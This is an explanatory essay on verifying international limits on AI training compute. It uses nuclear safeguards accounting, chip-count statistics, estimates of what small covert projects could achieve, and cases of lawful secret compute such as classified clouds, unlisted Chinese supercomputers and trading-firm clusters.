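The IAEA estimates that someone would need about 8 kilograms of plutonium to make a bomb. At a large plant, the smallest detectable loss is far greater. Rokkasho, a Japanese plant, is designed to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, containing about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA expects a standard error of 1% at reprocessing plants, which would be 80 kilograms at Rokkasho. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) point out in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* that this is ten times the amount needed for a bomb. By the formula, a loss would have to reach 263 kilograms before inspectors had a 95% chance of detecting it. (The usual published figure, 246 kilograms, implies a slightly smaller amount of plutonium.) If someone took 8 kilograms, the chance of an alarm would rise only from 5% to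 about 6%.

An operator could remove plutonium and let the loss pass as ordinary measurement error. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF", where MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". The operator could also reduce the unexplained loss by falsely recording some of the plutonium as waste, much as the owner of missing chips might report them as scrapped.

More accurate measurement would help, but progress has been slow. The 1% figure dates from the 1970s, and the IAEA still uses it. A former head of the agency's Rokkasho project said that even an error of 0.7% or 0.8% would leave the plant far from the 8-kilogram goal. For a time the IAEA adopted a looser standard based on what its methods could detect. Kuperman and colleagues criticize this as lowering the standard to fit the existing safeguards. An AI treaty could easily make the same mistake.

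The nuclear inspection system has done better than these figures suggest. Inspectors supplement accounting with seals, cameras and short-notice visits. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure of the system's strongest version. This record is encouraging, although a successful theft of 8 kilograms might never have been discovered.

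### The residue at Tokai

The best-known possible false alarm came from a plant at Tokai in Japan that made reactor fuel from plutonium. Soon after the plant opened in 1988, its operator noticed that powder was sticking inside the glove boxes, the enclosures where staff handle plutonium. By 1994, the plant's accounts showed about 69 kilograms of plutonium missing. The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* described this as enough for nine atomic bombs.

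WISE's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) reported that Japanese officials insisted the plutonium had built up as dust in 17 glove boxes. They had expected about 1.5 kilograms in each box, but three of the boxes held a total of 43 kilograms. Jinzaburo Takagi, an anti-nuclear physicist in Tokyo, asked why Japan could "get away with this" when North Korea was being criticized over smaller amounts.

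The operator could measure the dust without taking the boxes apart, but the error was about 15%, or 10 kilograms. Even if all 69 kilograms were in the boxes, this measurement could not rule out with 95% confidence that someone had taken 8 kilograms. WISE gives the official error as 10%, which would also have been too large.

The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the glove boxes open and measure the plutonium directly. The operator resisted until a campaign group, the Nuclear Control Institute, made the discrepancy public in 1994. The operator then shut the plant and spent $100 million on removing and cleaning old boxes and installing new ones. In November 1996 it announced that less than 10 kilograms remained unaccounted for.

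Most of the missing plutonium had therefore been residue. But Kuperman and colleagues point out that the clean-out never brought the gap below 8 kilograms, so it did not quite rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. It also took more than two years from the time the discrepancy became public, while the IAEA's goal for this kind of material was to detect a loss within a month. Yet the country was broadly cooperating with inspectors, and the IAEA did not accuse it of stealing anything.

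### A worldwide count of chips

Chips ought to be easier to count than plutonium powder, because each one can have a serial number. When nuclear material comes in separate, identifiable items, such as fuel assemblies, the IAEA expects the balance to be exactly zero and investigates any other result. Similarly, a single missing chip would be an anomaly if the chip registry were complete and honest. Otherwise, people have to estimate the totals, and the formula for plutonium becomes relevant.

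Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock of AI chips at 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Nobody knows the standard error of a worldwide balance of chips made, retired and located. If it were 1%, as at a reprocessing plant, or 202,000 H100-equivalents, the smallest loss with a 95% chance of detection would be about 665,000. That is more than six times as large as a 100,000-chip cluster. If such a cluster went missing, the chance of an alarm would be about 12%, compared with 5% when nothing is missing.

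The 1% is only an assumption, so the table shows other values too.

| Assumed standard error | In H100-equivalents | Smallest loss detected 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,200 | 66,000 |
| 0.15% | 30,300 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 202,000 | 665,000 |
| 5% | 1 million | 3.3 million |
| 15% | 3 million | 10 million |

Even a 5% standard error is probably too optimistic for the public estimates. When Nvidia disclosed how many Blackwell chips it had shipped, Epoch AI's estimate turned out to be 15% too low. A single comparison can't establish a standard error, but if the standard error of the worldwide total were 15%, half of the world's AI computing capacity would have to go missing before anyone could reliably detect the loss from the count.

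Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025. A worldwide count with an error of 1% would have been barely accurate enough to detect all of that smuggling combined, and it would not have shown where the chips went.

The formula also assumes that errors follow a bell curve whose width the inspectors know. This is reasonable when the total error comes from many small, unrelated errors that partly cancel out. But an estimate of the world's chips depends heavily on a few assumptions, such as the average price of each Nvidia model, and one bad assumption could produce a much larger gap than the formula allows for.

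### A stock that triples every year

Rapid growth makes a worldwide count harder still. At the end of 2025, the stock was growing 3.3-fold a year, or by about 66,000 H100-equivalents a day. If one agency counted chips leaving factories up to December 31 and another counted chips in data centers ten days earlier, their totals would differ by about 660,000 H100-equivalents because of the dates alone. An agreement could avoid this by requiring everyone to count as of the same day and to list chips in transit separately.

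If the count of today's stock of perhaps 60 million has a 1% error, the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect is about 2 million. To detect a missing cluster of 100,000, they would have needed an error of no more than 0.15% at the end of 2025, and would need about 0.05% today. The count would have to become about three times as accurate every year to stay equally useful.

Comparing the stock with a forecast is even less reliable. Suppose analysts expected the stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to grow by a factor of 3.3 in a year, and it grew by a factor of 3.4. They would find about 2 million more H100-equivalents than expected, even if there were no covert project.

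### Counting one site or shipment at a time

Inspectors can count chips one site or company at a time, which lets them detect smaller losses than a worldwide count would. At a site with 10,000 chips, a 1% standard error is 100 chips, and inspectors have a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 329. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 chips, of which about 50,000 were unaccounted for. Assuming a 1% error, that gap is about 37 standard errors in a count of the company's chips, but only a quarter of a standard error in a worldwide count.

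Counting more sites also produces more false alarms. Dividing 20.2 million chips into sites of 10,000 gives about 2,000 balances, so a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 100 false alarms per round of counting. Inspectors could raise the threshold until they expected only one per round. The smallest loss they could reliably detect at a site would then rise from 329 chips to about 500, still only 5% of the site's chips.

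A government could try to stay below that threshold by taking 50 chips from each of the 2,000 sites, for a total of 100,000. Whether this would work depends on the kind of error in the counts. The IAEA distinguishes random errors, which tend to cancel out over many measurements, from systematic errors, which repetition doesn't reduce. If the errors at the 2,000 sites were random and unrelated, inspectors could add up the results and detect a total loss as small as about 15,000 chips. But if every operator used inventory software that miscounted spare chips in the same way, the errors would add up. A shared error of only 0.1% would raise the smallest detectable total to about 68,000.

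Counting more often helps because each count covers a smaller amount. Rokkasho would process about 154 kilograms of plutonium a week, so a weekly balance with an error of 1% could detect a sudden loss of about 5 kilograms. Lyman explains that this is unworkable because measuring everything in a large plant takes about a week. Inspectors could check chips' serial numbers more often without stopping the data center if they had a trustworthy way to read them.

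Local balances can still miss losses for a long time. At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. The first sign came in March 2005, eight months after the leak began, when the amount the plant measured on arrival did not match the expected amount. This comparison revealed the leak before any of the plant's safety instruments did, but the operator had claimed four years earlier that it could track plutonium in nearly real time.

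The formula can also set a target for compute accounting. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 8% of a year's chip-days at a site with 100,000 H100s. To have a 95% chance of detecting a run of that size, inspectors would need a standard error below 2.4% of the site's annual capacity. At a site ten times as large, the standard error would have to be below 0.24%, and uncertainty about idle time alone could easily exceed that limit.

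The main weakness of local balances is that they need a reliable starting list. They can show that chips have left a declared site, but not that chips are in an undeclared building, and they can't be calculated at all for chips with no known owner. According to Baker, nuclear inspectors' earlier system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Precise local counts would therefore be most valuable for new chips, which inspectors could follow from the factory.

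### How likely an alarm is to be right

A test that is right most of the time can still produce mostly false alarms if covert sites are rare. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate sites, and exactly one of them houses a covert project. Inspectors have a test that flags 95% of covert sites and only 2% of innocent ones. They should expect it to flag about 20 of the 999 innocent sites, along with the covert site if they are lucky. The chance that any particular flagged site is the covert one is therefore:

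0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 999 × 0.02) = 4.5%

A second test can help. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first test's, only 0.04% of innocent sites will fail both, or 0.4 sites on average. The covert site will fail both about 90% of the time. A site that fails both then has about a 69% chance of being the covert one.

| Tests that the site has failed | Innocent sites expected to fail | Chance that the site is covert |
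|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 4.5% |
| Two, with unrelated errors | 0.4 | 69% |
| Two, with half of the first test's false alarms repeated by the second | 10 | 8% |
| Three, with unrelated errors | 0.008 | 99% |

The third row is closer to what inspectors should expect, because the same innocent facts often produce several warning signs. Nearly all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat, so a power meter and an infrared camera largely measure the same thing. A building full of ordinary web servers would fail both tests, and its rooftop chillers would probably look suspicious too. Repeating a test a month later doesn't help much if the same servers are still running.

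Two groups of inspectors may also be less independent than they appear. During the leak at Thorp, inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, had access to the operator's accounts and ran their own statistical tests on data from the plant. Lyman found no indication that they noticed the loss before the operator did. Estimates of missing chips have a similar problem when one analyst borrows another's figures.

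Combining tests works better when they fail for different reasons. A clerical error in a chip registry would not obviously affect a warehouse's electricity bill, so a site with both a gap in its chip records and an unexplained load of 10 megawatts deserves more attention than one with two signs of heat. Even so, both findings could have the same innocent cause. If a company was late in registering a new data center, its chips would be missing from the records and the undeclared building would draw a lot of power. Both measurements would be correct, so more measurements of the same kind would only confirm them.

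All these percentages also depend on how common covert projects are, which nobody knows. If inspectors thought there was only a 50% chance that the 1,000 sites included a covert one, the 69% would fall to 53%. Good intelligence about where to look can be almost as useful as a second test. If a whistleblower's tip narrowed the search to 50 sites that definitely included the covert one, a single alarm would mean a 49% chance that the flagged site was covert, instead of 4.5%.

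Inspectors could instead make one test stricter. In the original example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1% before a flagged site was as likely to be covert as innocent. In a test based on counting, inspectors would then have a 95% chance of detecting a loss only if it reached about 4.7 standard errors, rather than 3.29. With a 1% error on the worldwide stock in 2025, a loss of that size is more than 950,000 H100-equivalents.

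The acceptable number of false alarms depends on their consequences. Lyman argued in 2005 that nuclear inspectors should tolerate more of them, because people had accepted more sensitive airport security since the September 11 attacks. But a false alarm at an airport usually delays people by a few minutes, while the one at Tokai led to a shutdown and a $100 million clean-out. Kuperman and colleagues warn that if false alarms are too frequent, operators may ignore them or even switch off the detectors.

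## What could a project too small to be noticed achieve?

Even perfectly accurate inspectors would miss a dangerous project that needed very little compute. Developers need less compute every year to reach a given level of ability, so a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today may take only 1,000 in a few years. A hidden project of that size could probably copy what others had done openly a year or two before. Overtaking the open projects would be much harder, unless an agreement had made them stop.

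### How fast the requirement falls

Better algorithms and better training data both reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion essay from February 2026, gives a best guess that this compute falls tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study with a lower range of two- to sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how it averages its data.

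The time for a tenfold fall, in years, is 1 ÷ log₁₀(yearly fall).

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Months for a 10-fold fall | Months for a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 40 | 80 |
| 6-fold | 15 | 31 |
| 10-fold | 12 | 24 |
| 16-fold | 10 | 20 |
| 60-fold | 7 | 14 |

Once the compute needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen 100-fold, a model that used to take 10^26 FLOP takes 10^24, which 1,000 H100s can do in a month. A site that size looks much like a hospital from outside. Chips also become about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year, so if the compute needed falls tenfold a year, the electricity needed falls about 16-fold.

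The estimates differ so much because the data are poor. Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used, and tests of ability become too easy within a few years, so researchers may have only a handful of models to draw a trend from. The estimates that Epoch AI collected range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. One of them relies on the assumption that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, and a critic has argued that dropping this assumption could make the estimated rate up to nine times slower. A fall of several-fold a year seems likely, but a treaty should not depend on a precise figure.

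### How far behind a small project would be

All these figures describe how little compute developers need to match an ability that someone has already reached. Part of the reduction comes from distillation, in which a new model learns from the answers of an older, stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the older model's abilities with 3% of the compute. A hidden project could use distillation to catch up, but only if a stronger model already exists to learn from.

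Some improvements also work better in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design it replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that for anyone limited to runs of 10^18 FLOP, algorithms have improved only about half as fast as usually estimated.

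This matters for hobbyists, but it offers little protection against a covert project. One H100 can do 10^18 FLOP in about 42 minutes, and 1,000 of them can do a million times as much in a month. At that scale, a hidden project would probably get most of the benefit of the improvements found so far.

If methods improve tenfold a year, a hidden project with a hundredth of the leading companies' compute and full knowledge of their methods would be roughly 1.2 years behind them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Combined with the better methods, that would make the leaders' runs 5 × 10 = 50 times as effective each year, so they would take log(100) ÷ log(50), or about 1.2 years, to improve a hundredfold. If the hidden project could not add chips, it would fall another five months behind every year.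 The initial gap would be two years if methods improved only twofold a year, and ten months if they improved 50-fold. Companies keep many of their methods secret, so the actual gap would probably be wider.

### The covert project in Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modeled a much larger covert project. The group's scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes Plan A, which the group recommends but does not predict. In this plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, companies publish all their research, and nobody builds superintelligence (AI smarter than humans in every way) until 2040.

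In one branch of the scenario, China hides about 500,000 of the world's roughly 200 million H100-equivalents, or one in 400. A reader worked out that this project would apparently need until about 2044 to build superintelligence, and asked why it would take more than ten years to do what an open race would do in one. The AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress, and the hidden project would have far less of it than an ordinary one.

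The group estimates in *How much slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute?* that a developer whose compute for research and training falls to a tenth progresses about six times more slowly, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. Progress slows by less than tenfold because the developer keeps finding better algorithms, which let it do more with the remaining compute. If research into algorithms produced almost no improvement, progress would slow by the full tenfold.

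Suppose the leading open company had 20 million H100-equivalents, 40 times as many as the hidden project. If every tenfold gap in compute means a sixfold slowdown, a 40-fold gap means a slowdown of 6^1.6, or about 18, so the hidden project would need about 18 years to make a year of the leader's progress. If the slowdown per tenfold gap were 3.5 or 8 instead of 6, it would need about 7 or 28 years. The scenario's answer is therefore at least consistent with the group's model. But this calculation applies the rule to a gap well beyond tenfold, and it leaves out whatever the project could copy from published research. Plan A tries to limit such copying by steering companies toward using more compute instead of finding better algorithms.

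By today's standards this is also a very large project, able to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in six days. In the scenario, better lie detectors and other new ways of checking make everyone very confident by 2040 that no such project exists. The AI Futures Project is less sure about detection without these methods, but still thinks inspectors would very likely find a project of that size.

Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, writes that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and still have "substantial uncertainty." Most of the uncertainty about the sixfold figure comes from not knowing how fast algorithms and data are improving, which the estimates above also disagree on. Larsen also wants more research on how much a project could gain by distillation and whether companies can prevent the theft of their models.

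A small project could steal a trained model instead of training one, which would make estimates of what it could train irrelevant. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. A search for training-scale compute would miss a project that only runs a stolen model.

### Training spread over many small sites

A large project could also do without a large building by training one model across several smaller sites. In this approach, called distributed training, the sites exchange results less often, or in a more compact form, than chips in one data center do. Leading companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on doing this efficiently.

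MIRI has proposed an agreement under which operators would have to register all but very small clusters of chips. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports that the original rule left a gap, which MIRI has closed by also counting a cluster's memory. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered chips and multiplies the number of sites needed by five, to tens of thousands. Technicians would have to visit each site.

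MIRI concludes that such an operation would be unlikely to stay secret. That seems right for a frontier-scale model today, although the cost estimate comes from a simulation that extrapolates to sizes nobody has tried. The argument weakens as the compute requirement falls. If a model needed a hundredth of the compute, the project would need hundreds of sites instead of tens of thousands, and far fewer people would know about them.

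The project would still need as many chips, so a good chip registry could show that some were missing. Inspectors could also require owners to register even smaller clusters. Barnett notes that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive. It would cover many more owners who have no interest in training large models.

### If everyone else has stopped

A small hidden project looks like a poor investment while others are developing AI openly, because its models would be a year or more out of date and its rivals would have far more chips to run theirs on. But after a general halt to AI development, the project would have no competition.

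In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, a co-author wrote that 100,000 hidden chips would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A, but might or might not bring one during a long halt. By 2040, a project that had kept working since 2030 might have made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient and be a few years from automating AI research.

The author was replying to a reader who wanted countries to dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. The reader put the chance that espionage would reveal a covert project at over 70%, and added that AI chips probably break after about five years. The 70% figure is only a guess, and it still leaves the project a fair chance of staying hidden. The argument about chips is stronger, because without new ones a project would lose much of its capacity long before a ten-year halt ended.

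A real halt would also slow the fall in compute requirements. They fall so quickly because a large industry tests ideas on enormous numbers of chips, and many of the results spread. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, informally guesses that a government ban on such research would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. A covert project would then have to make most of its own discoveries.

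Some of those discoveries would need very little equipment. According to an earlier analysis that Scher cites, developers made about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP, which one H100 could do in a month. No known method could find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and a project needs more chips to find out which.

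A small project would be most dangerous if governments capped the size of training runs but let research continue. Developers working openly would have to stay below the cap, while published improvements would let smaller and smaller clusters produce the abilities it was meant to prevent. At the tenfold yearly rate, 1,000 hidden H100s could do after two years what took 100,000 on the day the cap began. This is why Barnett and Scher both want to restrict research as well as chips. Governments could also keep lowering the cap, but they would have to inspect smaller and smaller sites.

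### Signs that don't depend on compute

Even if a covert project hides its chips, its staff, funding or results may reveal it. Scher lists 28 ways to check whether anyone is doing forbidden research. Eight of them target covert projects, and Scher expects whistleblowers and traditional intelligence gathering to be the most effective of these.

Governments could encourage whistleblowers by offering anonymity, money, and asylum for them and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial wrongdoing 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. If each of 100 staff has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. With 20 staff, it takes five years to reach 63%. A government running such a project could lower these odds by choosing loyal staff and telling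 most of them little, and inspectors would still have to decide whether to believe a report.

A project that needs less compute doesn't necessarily need fewer skilled people, and researchers may attract attention by changing jobs. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and Barnett thinks a government might struggle to recruit the best of them without anyone noticing. Inspectors could interview those most likely to be involved and look into unexplained moves, though most moves will have innocent explanations.

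Spending is a less independent warning sign, because it falls with the amount of compute needed. Intelligence agencies could look for unusual payments for chips, cloud rental or staff. A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs $140 million, which is hard to disguise. If the compute requirement fell 100-fold, the same result would cost $1.4 million, which many ordinary companies could spend without attracting attention. Salaries might then be a clearer sign than chip purchases.

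The results of secret research could also reveal it. If inspectors test a company's new model and find it much more capable than the declared compute and methods can explain, someone may have done undeclared work. Scher also suggests checking training code at monitored data centers for new methods, since a covert project might want to use its discoveries on a larger cluster than it could hide. Neither check works on a model that never leaves a secret site. Nobody can yet predict a model's abilities accurately from the resources that went into it, so a surprisingly capable model would justify an investigation but would not prove a violation.

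If AI systems could do research themselves, a project could replace many of its experts with copies of a model, leaving fewer recruits to trace and fewer employees who might talk. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem in verifying research restrictions, especially once AI systems can do most of the research. Inspectors would then have to rely more on finding chips, while further progress in algorithms reduced the number of chips a project had to hide.

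## Which lawful secret uses of compute would look the same?

Governments and companies lawfully own some of the compute that outsiders can't explain. Spy agencies keep their data centers secret, China has left its fastest supercomputers off public rankings, cloud companies hide building plans from rivals, and trading firms own thousands of chips for private research.

A site with 10,000 H100s is about the smallest that analysts can usually recognize from outside, while 100,000 H100s are enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. The supercomputers and trading clusters whose size is known are mostly near the 10,000 level, so inspectors could mistake one for a hidden training site. Government clouds can be far above the 100,000 level. They are too large to hide, but a forbidden training run inside one could easily go unnoticed.

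### Classified government data centers

Amazon has run isolated data centers for American agencies since 2014, when it opened a cloud region (a group of linked data centers) for top-secret work. It has since announced that it will spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for the American government. Construction was due to start in 2026 on new data centers that will add nearly 1.3 gigawatts, enough to power about a million H100s. Outsiders can't tell how much of this capacity is for classified work, because the total includes a region for unclassified government data.

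Other companies are entering the same business. Oracle has ten cloud regions for the American government and its customers, some of which handle top-secret work. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in May that the Pentagon had approved AI from eight companies for networks that carry secret or more sensitive data. According to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026), CoreWeave, which rents chips to the largest AI laboratories, plans to run its cloud inside the sealed facilities where agencies keep classified intelligence.

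The agencies probably don't have a large secret reserve of chips. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that they run their classified models mainly on Amazon's cloud and are acutely short of the best chips because they budgeted too little for suitable facilities in past years.

Classified data centers may soon train models as well as run them. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan to train copies of companies' existing models on military secrets in accredited data centers. This usually takes much less compute than training from scratch. Training a trillion-parameter model on another 100 billion tokens would take 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of a 10^26 FLOP training run. But an outsider couldn't tell whether a classified site was doing that or something a hundred times larger.

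A government could also build a frontier model of its own. Such a project might be lawful and still more dangerous than most covert ones. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated that an American national project could gather 27 million H100-equivalents and complete a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. It would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho left open how secret the project would be. The government could not hide the power plants, but it could refuse to discuss what it was training.

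### Supercomputers missing from the rankings

TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, depends on operators to submit their own results. China stopped submitting its fastest machines around 2021, after the United States restricted exports to some Chinese supercomputing organizations. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* reports that Chinese researchers told Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the ranking, that they weren't permitted to submit. China's own ranking listed its top machine without a name or an operator, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers*.

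Outsiders learned of two unlisted machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, from scientific papers. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) reports that OceanLight, which it calls the new Sunway, has 102,400 processors, each with a peak speed of 55 × 10^12 FLOP a second in a number format common in AI training. Their combined peak speed equals that of about 5,700 H100s. The paper also mentions a small pilot system built from a processor called the LX2.

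Ten months later, China revealed a full-size supercomputer with the same processor. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) ranked the previously unlisted machine, in Shenzhen, as the world's fastest. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) puts its peak speed for AI work at 11 × 10^18 FLOP a second, equal to about 11,000 H100s.

LineShine draws 42 megawatts, enough for 32,000 H100s, so an analyst who judged it by its cooling equipment would overestimate its value for AI training about threefold. A chip registry might omit it, because it uses general-purpose processors instead of AI chips. Its known work is scientific, including climate forecasts and drug discovery, but Dongarra reports that it can also train AI models.

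A machine's absence from the TOP500 list is weak evidence of a covert project, because American cloud companies don't submit most of their largest machines. The Express Tribune (2026) quotes Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California as saying that the LineShine supercomputer "would not crack the top five" if those companies submitted theirs.

### Shell companies and code names

Data center developers often hide their plans for ordinary commercial reasons. Land becomes more expensive once the owner knows Google wants it, and a competitor might bid for the same site. Quartz (2026) explains that developers buy land through shell companies and ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. Google's projects in Arkansas, for example, went by Willowbend Capital and Forgelight Ventures. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reviewed more than 30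 proposals in 14 states and found that most involved both nondisclosure agreements and apparent shell companies.

Some of these projects are very large. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) describes a Louisiana site that officials discussed under the names "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel". Its first phase will draw 300 megawatts, enough for about 230,000 H100s. State filings listed another Louisiana site as "Project Sucre", under a company called Laidley, before Axios' *Meta planning big data center in Louisiana* (2024) reported that Meta was behind it. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* gives that site's planned capacity as 5 gigawatts, enough for nearly four million H100s, and says it will house Meta's largest training cluster.

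This secrecy usually ends before the chips arrive, so inspectors who noticed unexplained construction could often wait for an announcement. Officials began signing agreements about the 300-megawatt site in December 2024, and the state announced it in May 2026, at least a year before it could start operating.

Developers keep other details secret for longer. *Meta wants to keep Hyperion data center details protected* (Muller, 2026) reported that Meta was appealing an order to hand over records about the site's electricity needs and other matters, which it considers trade secrets. It may also be unclear who is using a data center, even when its owner is known. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that AI companies' agreements to rent particular data centers are sometimes secret.

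Commercial secrecy is probably the easiest kind to resolve. Microsoft said in March 2026 that it would stop using nondisclosure agreements with local governments, and one Louisiana parish published its full agreement for a $10 billion data center. An inspectorate would ask for less than public disclosure, because it could keep a developer's answers confidential.

### Trading firms

Some trading firms own large clusters to train models that predict prices. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, bought 10,000 Nvidia A100s in 2020, according to NSDPI (2025), a national security institute at the University of Virginia. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so the cluster equaled roughly 3,200 H100s. The purchase was legal, and High-Flyer made it about three years before moving into language models and setting up the AI developer DeepSeek. In May 2023, 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023)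 called the fund a "hidden AI giant" and reported that at most five Chinese companies had more than 10,000 such chips.

An inspector who asked about those chips in 2021 could have accepted "financial research" as a true explanation. Two years later that explanation would have been out of date, but the chip registry and the power meter might have shown no change. An explanation therefore needs an expiry date, after which the operator must reconfirm it.

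Other trading firms have since built clusters of similar or greater size. XTX Markets has about 250 employees and more than 25,000 AI chips. Data Center Dynamics notes that the firm doesn't specify the type, which matters because 25,000 A100s would be about 8,000 H100-equivalents. Jane Street's *A look inside our newest data center* describes a site in Texas with 4,032 chips in 56 racks. Each rack holds 72 chips, as Nvidia's standard Blackwell racks do, so the site probably has about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The site is hardly secret, since Jane Street gave a podcaster a tour, but from outside it would be difficult to distinguish from a small covert project.

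### Comparing the cases with a covert project

The table converts power into chips at 1.3 kilowatts per H100, so the three largest sites could have several times as much computing capacity as the table shows if they use newer chips. The last column assumes that the whole cluster trains one model as efficiently as H100s would.

| Case | H100-equivalents | Time for a run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
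| High-Flyer, 2020 | 3,200 | 2.5 years |
| OceanLight | 5,700 | 17 months |
| Jane Street, one Texas site | about 10,000 | 10 months |
| LineShine | 11,000 | 9 months |
| XTX Markets | 8,000 if A100s, 25,000 if H100s | 4 to 12 months |
| "Project Lightning", first phase | 230,000 | 13 days |
| Amazon's government expansion | 1 million | 3 days |
| Meta in Louisiana, as planned | nearly 4 million | 18 hours |

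LineShine and the larger trading clusters are the most likely to cause a false alarm. Each could complete a major training run within about a year, and an outsider who found one would have to rely on the operator to explain its purpose. High-Flyer's original cluster was small enough that it would be unlikely to raise suspicion at this threshold, but that would change if the threshold were lowered because dangerous models needed less compute.

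Inspectors would have difficulty checking the work done at Amazon's government sites. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would use less than 1% of the computing capacity of a million H100s over a year. A trading firm could show inspectors its job records in confidence, but an intelligence agency would probably refuse, so classified computing is the hardest kind to account for.

### Exemptions for national security

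The EU AI Act's exclusion for military, defense and national security AI covers private contractors as well as armies, if the system has no other purpose. The exclusion depends only on purpose, so it applies regardless of how much compute was used for training. If the developer later offers the system to civilians, the Act applies only from then on, after the training is over. The EU's treaties also allow a member state to withhold information when it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests.

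The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI has a similar gap. It does not cover national defense, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

Neither law was meant to verify limits on training, and governments might well have refused to accept them without these exemptions. In an agreement that did limit training, the same exemption would let a government answer almost any question from inspectors. If factory records showed that 500,000 chips went to a country and inspectors could find only 380,000, the government could reply that the other 120,000 were in classified facilities. It would say this whether it had a lawful secret program or a covert project, so the answer wouldn't help inspectors tell which. An exemption would also cover the military projects that rivals are likely to fear most.

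In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect armies and intelligence agencies to use AI for secret purposes, and they assume that future treaties might have to regulate even those uses in detail. They conclude that states can't yet verify rules about the computing done in data centers, but probably could after about five years of serious effort.

### Accounting for secret computing without revealing it

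A government could declare how many chips it holds for classified work without giving their locations or uses. It could then attribute no more than that number of missing chips to classified work. If the government in the example had declared 40,000 in advance, it would still have to explain 80,000 of the missing 120,000.

Under nuclear inspection rules, a country may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a permitted military use, such as submarine fuel. It has to keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material, but doesn't have to reveal classified details of the use. No international rule requires similar reporting for AI chips. Even if one did, a government could declare more chips than it has, to leave room for a covert project, so inspectors would need some way to check the total.

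Inspectors with security clearances could visit the sites. Individual countries have officials, such as agencies' inspectors general, who can examine secret programs. These officials could assure their own legislature that a classified site had stayed within a limit, but they would do little to reassure a rival country, and the United States would not give a Chinese inspector a clearance.

Foreign inspectors can visit a sensitive site if the host is allowed to cover parts of it. The Chemical Weapons Convention calls this "managed access". The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors choose a random sample of rooms, but it must make every reasonable effort to address their concerns about what they can't see. New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, let inspectors count warheads that the host had covered.

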